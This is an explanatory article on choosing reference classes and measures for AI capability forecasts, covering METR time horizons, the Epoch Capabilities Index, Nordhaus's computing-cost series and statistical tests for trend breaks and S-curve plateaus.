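# Choosing reference classes for AI forecasts when a new architecture or training method may break past trends

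## What a reference class is and how a new platform can upset it

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to predict it. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that set. An insurer who wants to know whether a man of fifty will reach sixty-one looks at what happened to earlier men of fifty. Those men are the reference class, and the share who reached sixty-one is the base rate. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) reason the same way from earlier AI systems or other earlier technologies. But every few years developers change how they build AI systems, which makes it hard to tell which older cases still resemble what comes next.

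### The outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the method its modern form in the late 1970s. They argued that people making a prediction focus on the details of the case and neglect the statistics of similar cases, even when they know those statistics. Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo later named the two approaches the inside view, which means forecasting from how the case itself works, and the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out.

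Kahneman had seen the difference himself on a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum about judgement and decision-making. The members estimated that they needed another eighteen to thirty months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had fared from a comparable stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Minutes earlier, the expert's own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's, but the team took another eight years to finish.

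The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure, reference class forecasting, for estimating the cost and duration of large construction projects. It has three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough to yield usable statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class, for example how far each project ran over its budget.
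3. Place the new project in that distribution and correct its forecast accordingly.

Suppose that half of all past rail lines overran their budgets by 40% or more. A planner who estimates that a new line will cost 100 million would then need a budget of 140 million to have an even chance of staying within it, unless there were good reason to expect this line to do better than the typical one. The hard part is choosing the reference class, after which the work is mostly routine, and the guidance that a class be "broad enough but narrow enough" doesn't help much with that choice.

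### John Smith's many classes

In *The Logic of Chance* (1876), the English logician John Venn asked how to find the right class, or "series" as he called it, for an individual, whereas textbook probability problems specify the class. The blog post *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces the passage. In his example, eight in ten men aged fifty live another eleven years, so John Smith, who is fifty, seems to have an 80% chance of reaching sixty-one. But Smith is also an Englishman and has consumption (tuberculosis), so he belongs to three classes with different survival rates: men of fifty, Englishmen of fifty and consumptives of fifty.

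Venn made the conflict starker with invented figures. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but benefits nine in ten consumptives. Smith is a consumptive Englishman, so the two statistics support opposite answers about whether he should go.

Consumptive Englishmen are the natural class to look at next, but we can infer almost nothing about them from the two known rates. If they make up less than a tenth of all Englishmen and less than a tenth of all consumptives, Madeira could harm all of them or help all of them, and both of Venn's figures would still hold. We would need separate records of consumptive Englishmen in Madeira, and there may be few. Matching Smith's age and trade as well would leave fewer still, and if we kept narrowing the class, it would eventually contain only Smith, whose outcome we are trying to forecast.

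This is the reference class problem. Philosophers have proposed rules for choosing among the classes, and none has won general agreement.

### A trend line is a reference class too

Extrapolating a trend also involves choosing a reference class, though the choice is easier to overlook. A forecaster who fits a line to past data points and extends it is treating the next point as a member of the same class, with the measured growth rate as the base rate. Starting the line in 2024 instead of 2019 makes the class narrower and leaves fewer cases in it.

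Much of the argument about AI trends concerns three measures:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a single score for a model's ability, which Epoch estimates from the model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra stood at the top of it in November 2026, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*
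- The time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%.
- Pretraining loss is how badly a base model (a language model that has so far learned only to predict text) predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better.

Time horizon is the easiest of these to use in an example, because its unit is hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that if a model has a two-hour horizon, METR would expect it to succeed half the time on tasks from METR's collection that take a human expert two hours. It does not mean that the AI works unattended for two hours, as the name leads some readers to think. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

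*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about two seconds for GPT-2, 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This growth is roughly exponential, so one number, the doubling time, summarises it.

### Platforms and trend breaks

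A platform is the neural network design, or architecture, and the training method that the leading AI systems of a period share. The training method is the procedure that sets the network's internal values. Transformers pretrained on large amounts of text are one platform. A platform shift happens when developers replace one platform with another or add a major new training stage to an existing one.

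Three examples come up often. In 2012 a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field soon moved to deep learning. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, an architecture that processes the words of a passage in parallel, whereas the leading language systems had read them in sequence. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Developers train these language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to work through a problem at length before answering. This shift added a training stage but kept the transformer.

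A platform shift is a change in how developers build systems, while a trend break is a change in the measured trend. Either can happen without the other. A sudden rise in spending could speed up a trend on an unchanged platform, and a new architecture could only keep an old trend going.

Trend breaks take different forms. In a level shift, the measure jumps once and then grows at its old rate. In a slope change, the rate itself becomes faster or slower. Both can happen together. In symbols, if the logarithm of the horizon followed the line a + bt before some date s, then after that date it follows

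a + bt + j + c(t − s)

where j is the size of the jump and c is the change in slope. A pure level shift has c = 0, and a pure slope change has j = 0.

Over a short stretch of data, a one-time jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose a horizon doubles every seven months, and a new training method multiplies it by four once, with no further effect. Any fourteen-month period that includes the jump will contain four doublings, two from the old trend and two from the jump, for an average of one every 3.5 months. A forecaster who projects that rate forward has included the jump in the reference class and is, in effect, predicting that it will keep happening.

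### Two forecasts from the same starting point

The figures in that illustration are close to those METR has published. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon and reported that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though the trend might have accelerated in 2024. Later estimates based only on recent models put the doubling time at around 3.5 months.

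Start from Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026), in a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, put that model's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, so call it 12 hours in February 2026. If d is the doubling time in months, the horizon after t months is

12 × 2^(t/d) hours

For February 2027, t is 12.

- With a seven-month doubling time, a year holds 12/7 = 1.71 doublings. That multiplies the horizon by 3.28 and gives about 39 hours.
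- With a 3.5-month doubling time, a year holds 12/3.5 = 3.43 doublings. That multiplies the horizon by 10.8 and gives about 130 hours.

One forecast is a working week and the other is more than three working weeks. Both use the same starting point, formula and period, so the whole gap comes from which models the forecaster includes in the reference class. The gap also widens with time, and after two years the same rates give about 130 and 1,390 hours.

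METR's re-estimates illustrate the role of the reference class. METR (2026) revised its collection of tasks in January 2026 and published doubling times on the old and new collections for different sets of models. The table applies each doubling time to the 12-hour starting point.

| Models counted | Doubling time, old tasks | Horizon after one year | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon after one year |
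|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 44 hours | 196 days | 44 hours |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 56 hours | 131 days | 83 hours |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 122 hours | 89 days | 206 hours |

(METR rounds 196 days to seven months. It is nearer six and a half, which is why the top row shows 44 hours and not 39. METR did not retest the oldest models on the new tasks, so the 2019 figure for those tasks borrows their old scores.)

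Within the old collection, dropping the models from before 2024 cuts the doubling time by 44%. Errors in METR's rough estimates of how long its tasks take people appear to have a smaller effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those estimates through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, although it did not test one possible bias, stronger human testers on the harder tasks. The horizons themselves are much less certain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 66 hours. But an error in the starting point raises or lowers both forecasts in the same proportion, so the faster one remains 3.3 times the slower.

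A forecaster could reasonably choose either class. The long trend already spans several changes in how developers trained their models, including the introduction of reasoning models. A forecaster may see the next new method as another change of the kind that has sustained the trend since 2019, and rely on the long average to smooth out a fast stretch. However, GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not use large-scale reinforcement learning, so it is not obvious that their rate of improvement bears on models that owe much of their skill to it. The narrow class is a closer match, but it has few members, which was also Smith's problem. METR's revised trend rests on only 11 leading models, and only some of those date from 2024 or later.

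Forecasters do face this choice between the long-run trend and the recent one. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The best model then stood at about five hours. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra moved slightly towards the recent trend and raised the median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. A 3.5-month doubling time, applied to the same five hours over the thirteen months from the model's release in November 2025, gives about 66 hours, far above that range.

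Then Opus 4.6 came out in February at 12 hours, and by early March Cotra guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. At the long-run rate, it would have grown to only about 32 hours in those ten months. Cotra had in effect switched reference classes, though Cotra also had evidence from outside the trend, such as AI agents that had written a working compiler.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's next round of measurements, published in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that relies on reporting by The Information, recent models could complete tasks of about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. That doubling time favours the recent class, but the evidence from the horizon length is less clear.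 Starting from 12 hours in February, a seven-month doubling time gives 29 hours by November and a 3.5-month doubling time gives 71. A working week of 40 hours falls between them, somewhat nearer the slow forecast. METR had also added much longer tasks in the meantime, so the February and November figures may not be on the same scale.

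## Choosing a measure that stays comparable across platforms

Two figures belong to one trend only if they measure the same thing on the same scale, so a forecaster has to pick a measure before deciding which part of its history to extrapolate. A possible platform shift narrows the choice, because a quantity that describes a component of one platform loses its meaning once developers stop using that component. A measure of performance on a job still applies after the shift, since any system that attempts the job can be scored, however it was built.

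Some measures of computing progress apply to only one kind of hardware, while others apply to many. Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, so it can't be extended back to vacuum-tube machines, which have none. The cost of a calculation can be compared across a clerk with a pencil, an adding machine and a laptop. In AI, pretraining loss is closer to the transistor count because only systems that predict text have one. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at its tasks without lowering this loss, so OpenAI's recent loss curve is a poor guide to progress in reasoning models.

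### Computing costs across seven platforms

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the speed and cost of 253 devices, from hand arithmetic to the personal computers of 2006. One unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person working on paper, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. No single test could cover the whole period, since most early machines could only add. Nordhaus used addition speed for those machines, formulas combining arithmetic speed with memory size for the first computers, and suites of programs for modern ones, then linked the results into a chain.

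The table shows the yearly fall in the cost of a unit of computing power, adjusted for inflation. The rates are logarithmic, so 45.1% means that each year's cost was e^−0.451, or 0.64, times the previous year's.

| Period | Main platforms | Fall in cost per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Hand, mechanical, electromechanical, relay | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–55 | Vacuum tube | 45.1% | 18 months |
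| 1955–65 | Vacuum tube, then transistor | 42.5% | 20 months |
| 1965–75 | Transistor, first microprocessors | 36.3% | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | Microprocessor, last transistor machines | 21.6% | 39 months |
| 1985–95 | Microprocessor | 74.3% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessor | 60.8% | 14 months |

Someone who extended the pre-war line from 1945 would have expected costs to fall about 6% in ten years, but on Nordhaus's fitted line they fell by a factor of 90. The break most likely came in 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. The pre-war data are crude, and estimates for some machines differ by a factor of three. A simpler comparison of period averages also puts the early decline at 1 to 5% a year, faster than the fitted line, but the break is far too large for either problem to obscure it.

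A decade later transistors began to replace vacuum tubes, and the trend continued. The estimated rate changed by only 3 points in 1955 and 6 in 1965, both well within the margin of error. But that margin is wide enough to hide a change of up to about 20 points. Nordhaus's regression also allows only for changes of slope, so it would have spread any one-off saving from the first transistor machines over the following years. The next clear acceleration came in 1985, more than a decade after the first microprocessor and with no new platform to explain it. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown before it either.

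A forecaster who expected every new platform to break this trend, or none to, would have been wrong. Seeing this requires a measure that covers all the platforms. Transistor density starts too late to capture the break of the 1940s, and it missed some of the progress even in its own era. From 1982 to 2001, Nordhaus's index of computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law implied.

When a measure chains different tests together, small errors at each link can add up. Nordhaus checked for this by having a modern Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, the kind of work the earliest machines did. The direct test showed the Dell to be 470 billion times as fast as a person, which is close to the chained index's figure of 410 billion for so long a span.

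The choice of measure can affect estimated trends more over short periods. Nordhaus compared two commercial benchmarks on 30 personal computers released within eleven months. The benchmarks ranked the machines almost identically, but the estimated improvement in performance per dollar was 38% a year on one and 24% on the other. The standard errors were about 20 percentage points, so noise may account for much of the gap. AI forecasters often estimate trends from periods about as short.

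### How the ECI joins benchmarks

AI benchmarks quickly become less useful for measuring progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic subjects, the best model scored 13.4% when the test came out, and Gemini 3.1 had reached 44.7% about a year later, according to Understanding AI. A test cannot separate strong models that all score near 100% or weak models that all score near 0%, so forecasters have to link several tests to track progress for more than a few years.

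Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. It resembles item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(a(θ − b))

- θ (theta) is the model's capability.
- b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as θ.
- a is the benchmark's slope. If its tasks are all about equally hard, a is large and scores climb steeply once a model reaches that level.
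- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

When capability equals difficulty, x is zero and the score is 50%. The example below uses two invented benchmarks with difficulties of 1.4 and 2.6, both with a slope of 4. The capabilities are Ho and colleagues' estimates for three real models, with o1 and GPT-5 at their high settings.

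| Model | Capability θ | Easier test (b = 1.4) | Harder test (b = 2.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 69% | 2% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 97% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99% | 55% |

Each test gives a wrong impression of progress after o1 because of where it sits on the curve. Progress appears to have nearly stopped on the easier test and to have sped up on the harder one.

In practice, Epoch has the scores and must estimate the capabilities from them. Suppose GPT-4 had taken only the easier test, GPT-5 only the harder one, and o1 both. For a score of p, the formula rearranges to θ − b = ln(p/(1 − p))/a. o1's two scores then imply that the harder test is about 1.2 units above the easier one. GPT-4 is 0.2 above the easier test's difficulty and GPT-5 is 0.05 above the harder test's, so GPT-5 is 1.2 + 0.05 − 0.2 = 1.05 units ahead of GPT-4, even though they share no test. The slopes are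 also unknown, so a real fit needs many models that, like o1, took more than one test. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The formula does not use a model's architecture, training or release date, so the index can be used across a platform shift, provided the new systems can take the tests. For the same reason, the method does not assume steady growth. Ho and colleagues nonetheless found that the best models improved roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

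METR calculates the time horizon similarly, by fitting a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, but it uses human working time instead of an estimated difficulty. The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues predict a model's horizon in minutes as e^(3.69θ − 4.58), which gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. But the conversion is exponential, so an error of 0.2 in θ doubles or halves the horizon.

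### Where the scale comes from

The ECI has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, while the published index uses other round numbers. The choice is harmless because a straight trend stays straight on any of these scales.

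The choice of scale can change how fast AI progress appears to be. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record of AI progress up to August 12, 2026, and tested this on six models that had taken both MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a score p, a gain on the old test went with an almost equal gain on the new one, in a ratio of 0.98. The ratio was 1.31 in raw percentage points and 1.98 in logarithms of the score. Depending on the scale, an analyst who switched tests midway could therefore conclude from the same six pairs of scores that progress was steady or that its pace had doubled. Claims about how models rank are much safer than claims about how fast they improve.

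The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a test into two halves would give it twice the weight. Labs also specialise. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. A nearly saturated test also adds noise. In the example above, moving from 98% to 99% on the easier test raises the estimate of θ by 0.18, or about four months of progress, while a one-point gain near the middle of the curve raises it by 0.01.

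Revising the tests can also change the measured trend. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Costa compared seven models measured on both versions and found that one doubling of the horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new. At that ratio, a seven-month doubling time becomes 5.8 months even though no AI system has changed. METR's doubling time for models from 2024 onward shortened by about as much. The ratio is rough because it rests on seven models (the 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39), and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take around 31 models. Until that many have been measured on both versions, it is safer to rescore old models on the new tasks than to join a trend line from the old tasks to one from the new.

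Costa's audit also found that 52 of the 71 measurements in the sample came from METR's time-horizon programme, so trends that look like separate confirmations may share its errors. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a time horizon and a published training-compute estimate, and none of the seven is an open-weight model. A forecaster who wants to plot time horizons against training compute instead of date has only those seven points to use.

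### Tasks that are easy to check

A platform shift can change how well a measure predicts performance on other tasks, even if the measure itself stays well defined. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, and benchmark designers favour these tasks for the same reason. When developers added large-scale reinforcement learning in 2024, models therefore improved most at the kind of work that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* acknowledges that the speedup it documents may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

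There is some direct evidence that ability is uneven across tasks. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) put horizons for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, though horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software. Its November update added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. However, when Kwa and colleagues split METR's original tasks into tidier and messier groups, they found that horizons had grown at similar rates in both. This suggests that messiness shortens horizons more than it slows their growth, but none of those tasks was as messy as writing a good research paper.

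Developers may also train their models to do well on a particular test, knowingly or not. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range that separated the leading models in 2025, and that the topics of those tasks were public. Nordhaus suspected that something similar had happened with supercomputers, whose scores on their standard benchmark rose by 87% a year, faster than those of ordinary machines.

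### Benchmark horizons and work inside the labs

The largest reported gap between benchmarks and ordinary work comes from the technology writer Ramez Naam. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with the length of task that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google, all at an 80% success rate. One set of estimates converts ECI scores into METR-style horizons, and another comes from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast AI progress.

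| Benchmark-based estimate | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion, same model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI conversion, leading model on September 1 | 133 | 177 |

The estimate in the last row is 26.7 hours, which gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Google's data come from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a published summary of the model's design and testing. OpenAI's come from its *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of coding agents in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed three quarters of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). They finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without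 human help. If they manage nearly half of tasks that long, their 50% horizon is probably around two hours, about ten times the 80% horizon. How dramatic Naam's ratios look therefore depends heavily on the success rate chosen.

Naam's post lists three objections from critics, including that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. Converting ECI scores into hours magnifies errors, but under Ho and colleagues' formula a factor of 33 equals 0.95 units of capability, nearly the whole distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A model's score is unlikely to be off by that much. A faulty conversion is more plausible, because forecasters now convert scores for models well beyond those that Ho and colleagues used to fit their formula.

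Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and Naam had little Anthropic data. Such a lead could explain part of the gap in the last row, which compares the best model anywhere with what OpenAI and Google use. It does not explain the gap in the first row, where both sides use the same model.

The objection about impossible tasks is the most damaging. People had completed METR's tasks, whereas a researcher may give an agent a job that nobody could finish as described. If a tenth of real assignments are impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if a fifth are, it must complete all the others. A comparison at a 50% threshold would be fairer because impossible tasks matter far less there. With a tenth of assignments impossible, the agent would need to complete 56% of the rest.

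Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. This matters more to a forecaster than the gap itself, since a constant ratio would not change the doubling time. But four months is short, and researchers choose what to delegate. If they assign harder work as the agents improve, success rates can stay flat while ability rises. OpenAI's method has other weaknesses. Its September success charts left out uncertain outcomes, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention, as The Rundown AI reported. Naam's comparison is good evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI can do unaided in a company, but much weaker evidence that progress is slow.

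### A checklist for a measure

- Could a system built in a completely different way receive a score? If not, use the measure only for forecasts within one platform.
- Have enough old and new systems taken the same version of the test? If not, fit the trend within one version.
- Do the best systems still fail a good share of the tasks, including the longest or hardest? Reject a test that they have nearly saturated.
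- Does the trend keep its shape on another reasonable scale, and with one or two benchmarks removed? If the shape changes, trust the ranking of systems and not the rate.
- Has a second group found the same trend with its own tasks? If not, widen the forecast's range.
- Does the score track the outcome that the forecast is about? If nobody has checked, forecast the score and treat the step to the outcome as a separate estimate with its own error.

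## Testing whether the trend has already changed

Once a forecaster has a suitable measure, they can test whether its latest values still follow the past trend. The test has to be strict because a line that is allowed to bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one.

### One line or two

1. Fit one straight line to the scores of the leading models, or to the logarithms of their time horizons. Add up the squared errors and call the sum RSS.
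2. Fit a line that bends once. Try every plausible date for the bend and keep the date with the smallest RSS.
3. Penalise the bent line for its extra parameters.
4. Backtest both lines: fit them to data up to a past date and score their predictions of what followed.

The usual penalty is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). When the errors are roughly normal, it is

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

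where n is the number of models and k the number of fitted quantities. A straight line has two, its level and slope. A bent line has four: a level, two slopes and the date of the bend. The lower BIC wins, and a lead of D corresponds to odds of roughly e^(D/2) to 1, which statisticians call a Bayes factor. With ten models, a bend has to cut the squared error by 37% just to break even.

Suppose ten models, released three months apart, score 99, 103, 105, 105, 107, 111, 113, 113, 119 and 124 on some index. A straight line fitted to these scores leaves a residual sum of squares of 27.9. If the trend can bend only at a release date, the best bent line turns at the eighth model, where its slope rises from 2 points a quarter to 5, and leaves 8.0. Its BIC is 7.87 lower than the straight line's, which corresponds to odds of about 50 to 1 in favor of the bend. But this difference depends heavily on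 which models are included.

| Models included | BIC, straight line | BIC, bent line | Lead of the bent line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 14.85 | 6.98 | 7.87 |
| Without the ninth | 14.45 | 7.73 | 6.72 |
| Without the tenth | 8.11 | 7.73 | 0.38 |
| Without either | 4.16 | 6.39 | −2.23 |

Nearly all the evidence comes from the tenth model. If its score is a fluke, or the index happens to favour it, there may be no break.

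An expanding-window backtest shows the same weakness. The forecaster fits both lines to the early models, predicts the later ones, adds one more model to the fit and repeats. When the lines are fitted to the first eight models, the straight line misses the last two by 3 and 6 points, and the bent line misses both by more. When they are fitted to the first nine, the bent line predicts the tenth exactly and the straight line is 4.7 points too low, but this is the only prediction where the bent line is more accurate.

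*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which rose steadily until the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the bend in the trend is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate increases from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. If it is placed one model later, at Opus 4.6, the new rate is 67.4 points a year, 4.28 times the old one, but this estimate relies on a single new model. By November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had put the speedup at about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That is much closer to the first estimate, which used more models.

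### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI ran the fullest test of this kind in April 2026. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. To each it fitted eight curves:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allows both a jump and a change of slope
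- a line that bends once if BIC favours a bend
- five smoothly accelerating curves, from one only slightly steeper than a line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date

Epoch compared the curves using an expanding-window backtest. The first fits used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The main score was the root-mean-square error on points within six months of the cutoff. Epoch chose six months in advance, as a compromise between testing a real forecast and working with the short history available.

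The researchers repeated the analysis on four versions of the data: models that set a record on release, the main numbered releases from three large labs, and two daily series of the best score so far. One of the daily series interpolates between records so that frequent releases do not look like faster progress. The researchers also dropped single models, or blocks covering a tenth of the daily data, to check how much each ranking depended on particular observations. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials stayed on the list of best performers.

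Separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. These conclusions held on all four versions of the data. However, several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on one growth rate. The evidence against a single straight line is much stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement. Epoch also chose the curves knowing that reasoning models had turned out to matter, whereas a forecaster in June 2024 could not have fitted a line to models that didn't exist yet. Backtesting can't remove this hindsight, although it does penalise curves that fit noise.

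A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which could explain why the pace did not change. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a break.

Epoch limits its finding to programming and mathematics because the three measures that accelerated mostly cover those subjects. Labs had set out to improve models at both, and answers in these subjects are easy to check, which suits reinforcement learning. Progress on other kinds of work may have continued at its old pace. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but a result from a single date can't show how fast models are improving.

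### When the break came

An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated a date for the change using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record on the ECI. The best-fitting bend fell on April 8, 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an acceleration that Epoch rounds to 90%. Adding the bend to a straight line lowered BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, for a Bayes factor of 5.7, which is moderate evidence. In 2,000 random resamplings of the data, the bent line had the lower BIC about 80% of the time. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The earlier rate is uncertain because only six of the 17 record-setters came before the bend, three of them from the winter of 2021–22.

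For METR's time horizon, the same analysis found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. A separate reanalysis of METR's leading models placed the change earlier. It refitted the trend line thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. The median date for the change was late April 2024, and 95% of the dates fell before mid-May.

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. The ECI bend and one of the two METR dates fall about five months before that release, too early for it to have started the faster trend. Non-reasoning models were also evidently improving fast enough to keep up with o1-preview. In the METR figures that Epoch AI republished, the non-reasoning model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, o1-preview reached 22 minutes in September, and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes in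 October.

The early dates are weaker evidence than they look, though, because these fits assume a bend without a jump. Suppose the trend really jumped by j at date s and also steepened by c. The new line, extended backwards, crosses the old one at

s − j/c

and a fit that allows no jump tends to put the bend near that crossing. On the ECI, c was about 7.1 points a year. A jump of only 3 points in September 2024 would therefore move the apparent bend back by five months, to April. Epoch's later study did find a jump.

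The release of reasoning models may partly explain a break in the trend, but the dates can't confirm this. Epoch warns that its split is not clean. Within a few months, developers gave models more computing power to answer questions, used more reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning. The next forecast depends on which of these changes mattered, and a breakpoint test cannot separate their effects.

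The time horizon is also an uneven measure of progress over this period. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models' time horizons passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024.

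Even so, the 2024 acceleration does not appear to be an artefact of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into time, and the rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's fit uses every task, so the flat stretch affects it less than one might expect. The break is still present as a change in ability, even if the horizons in hours are doubtful. The evidence for 2025 is less reassuring. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, and a co-author of METR's original study acknowledges that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the measured acceleration.

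### A plateau that fits the same data

An accelerating trend can also be the early part of an S-curve, which rises faster and faster, passes a midpoint and levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February paper, fitted such curves to METR's 15 leading models. A single S-curve had its midpoint on June 6, 2025, already in the past. The paper then proposed a model with two components:

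horizon = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

B is the ability of the base model and R is the contribution of reasoning training, which is zero for models without it. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and the two γ (gamma) terms set their sizes. Because B and R are multiplied, their product can look like steady exponential growth if one rises quickly as the other flattens. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows as successive components flatten, and levels off after the last. The estimated midpoints were November 2024 for the base-model curve and June 2026 for the reasoning curve. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential line until about July 3, 2026, and then flattened.

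The fit was better than METR's, with a mean squared error of 204 against 340, and the single S-curve's error was only 27. But these comparisons favour the S-curves. Ge and colleagues scored every curve on the data used to fit it, and they acknowledge that their model has more parameters. They also measured errors in minutes rather than doublings, so missing GPT-4's entire five-minute horizon counts about as much as missing GPT-5's by 4%. A handful of recent AI models therefore determine the result.

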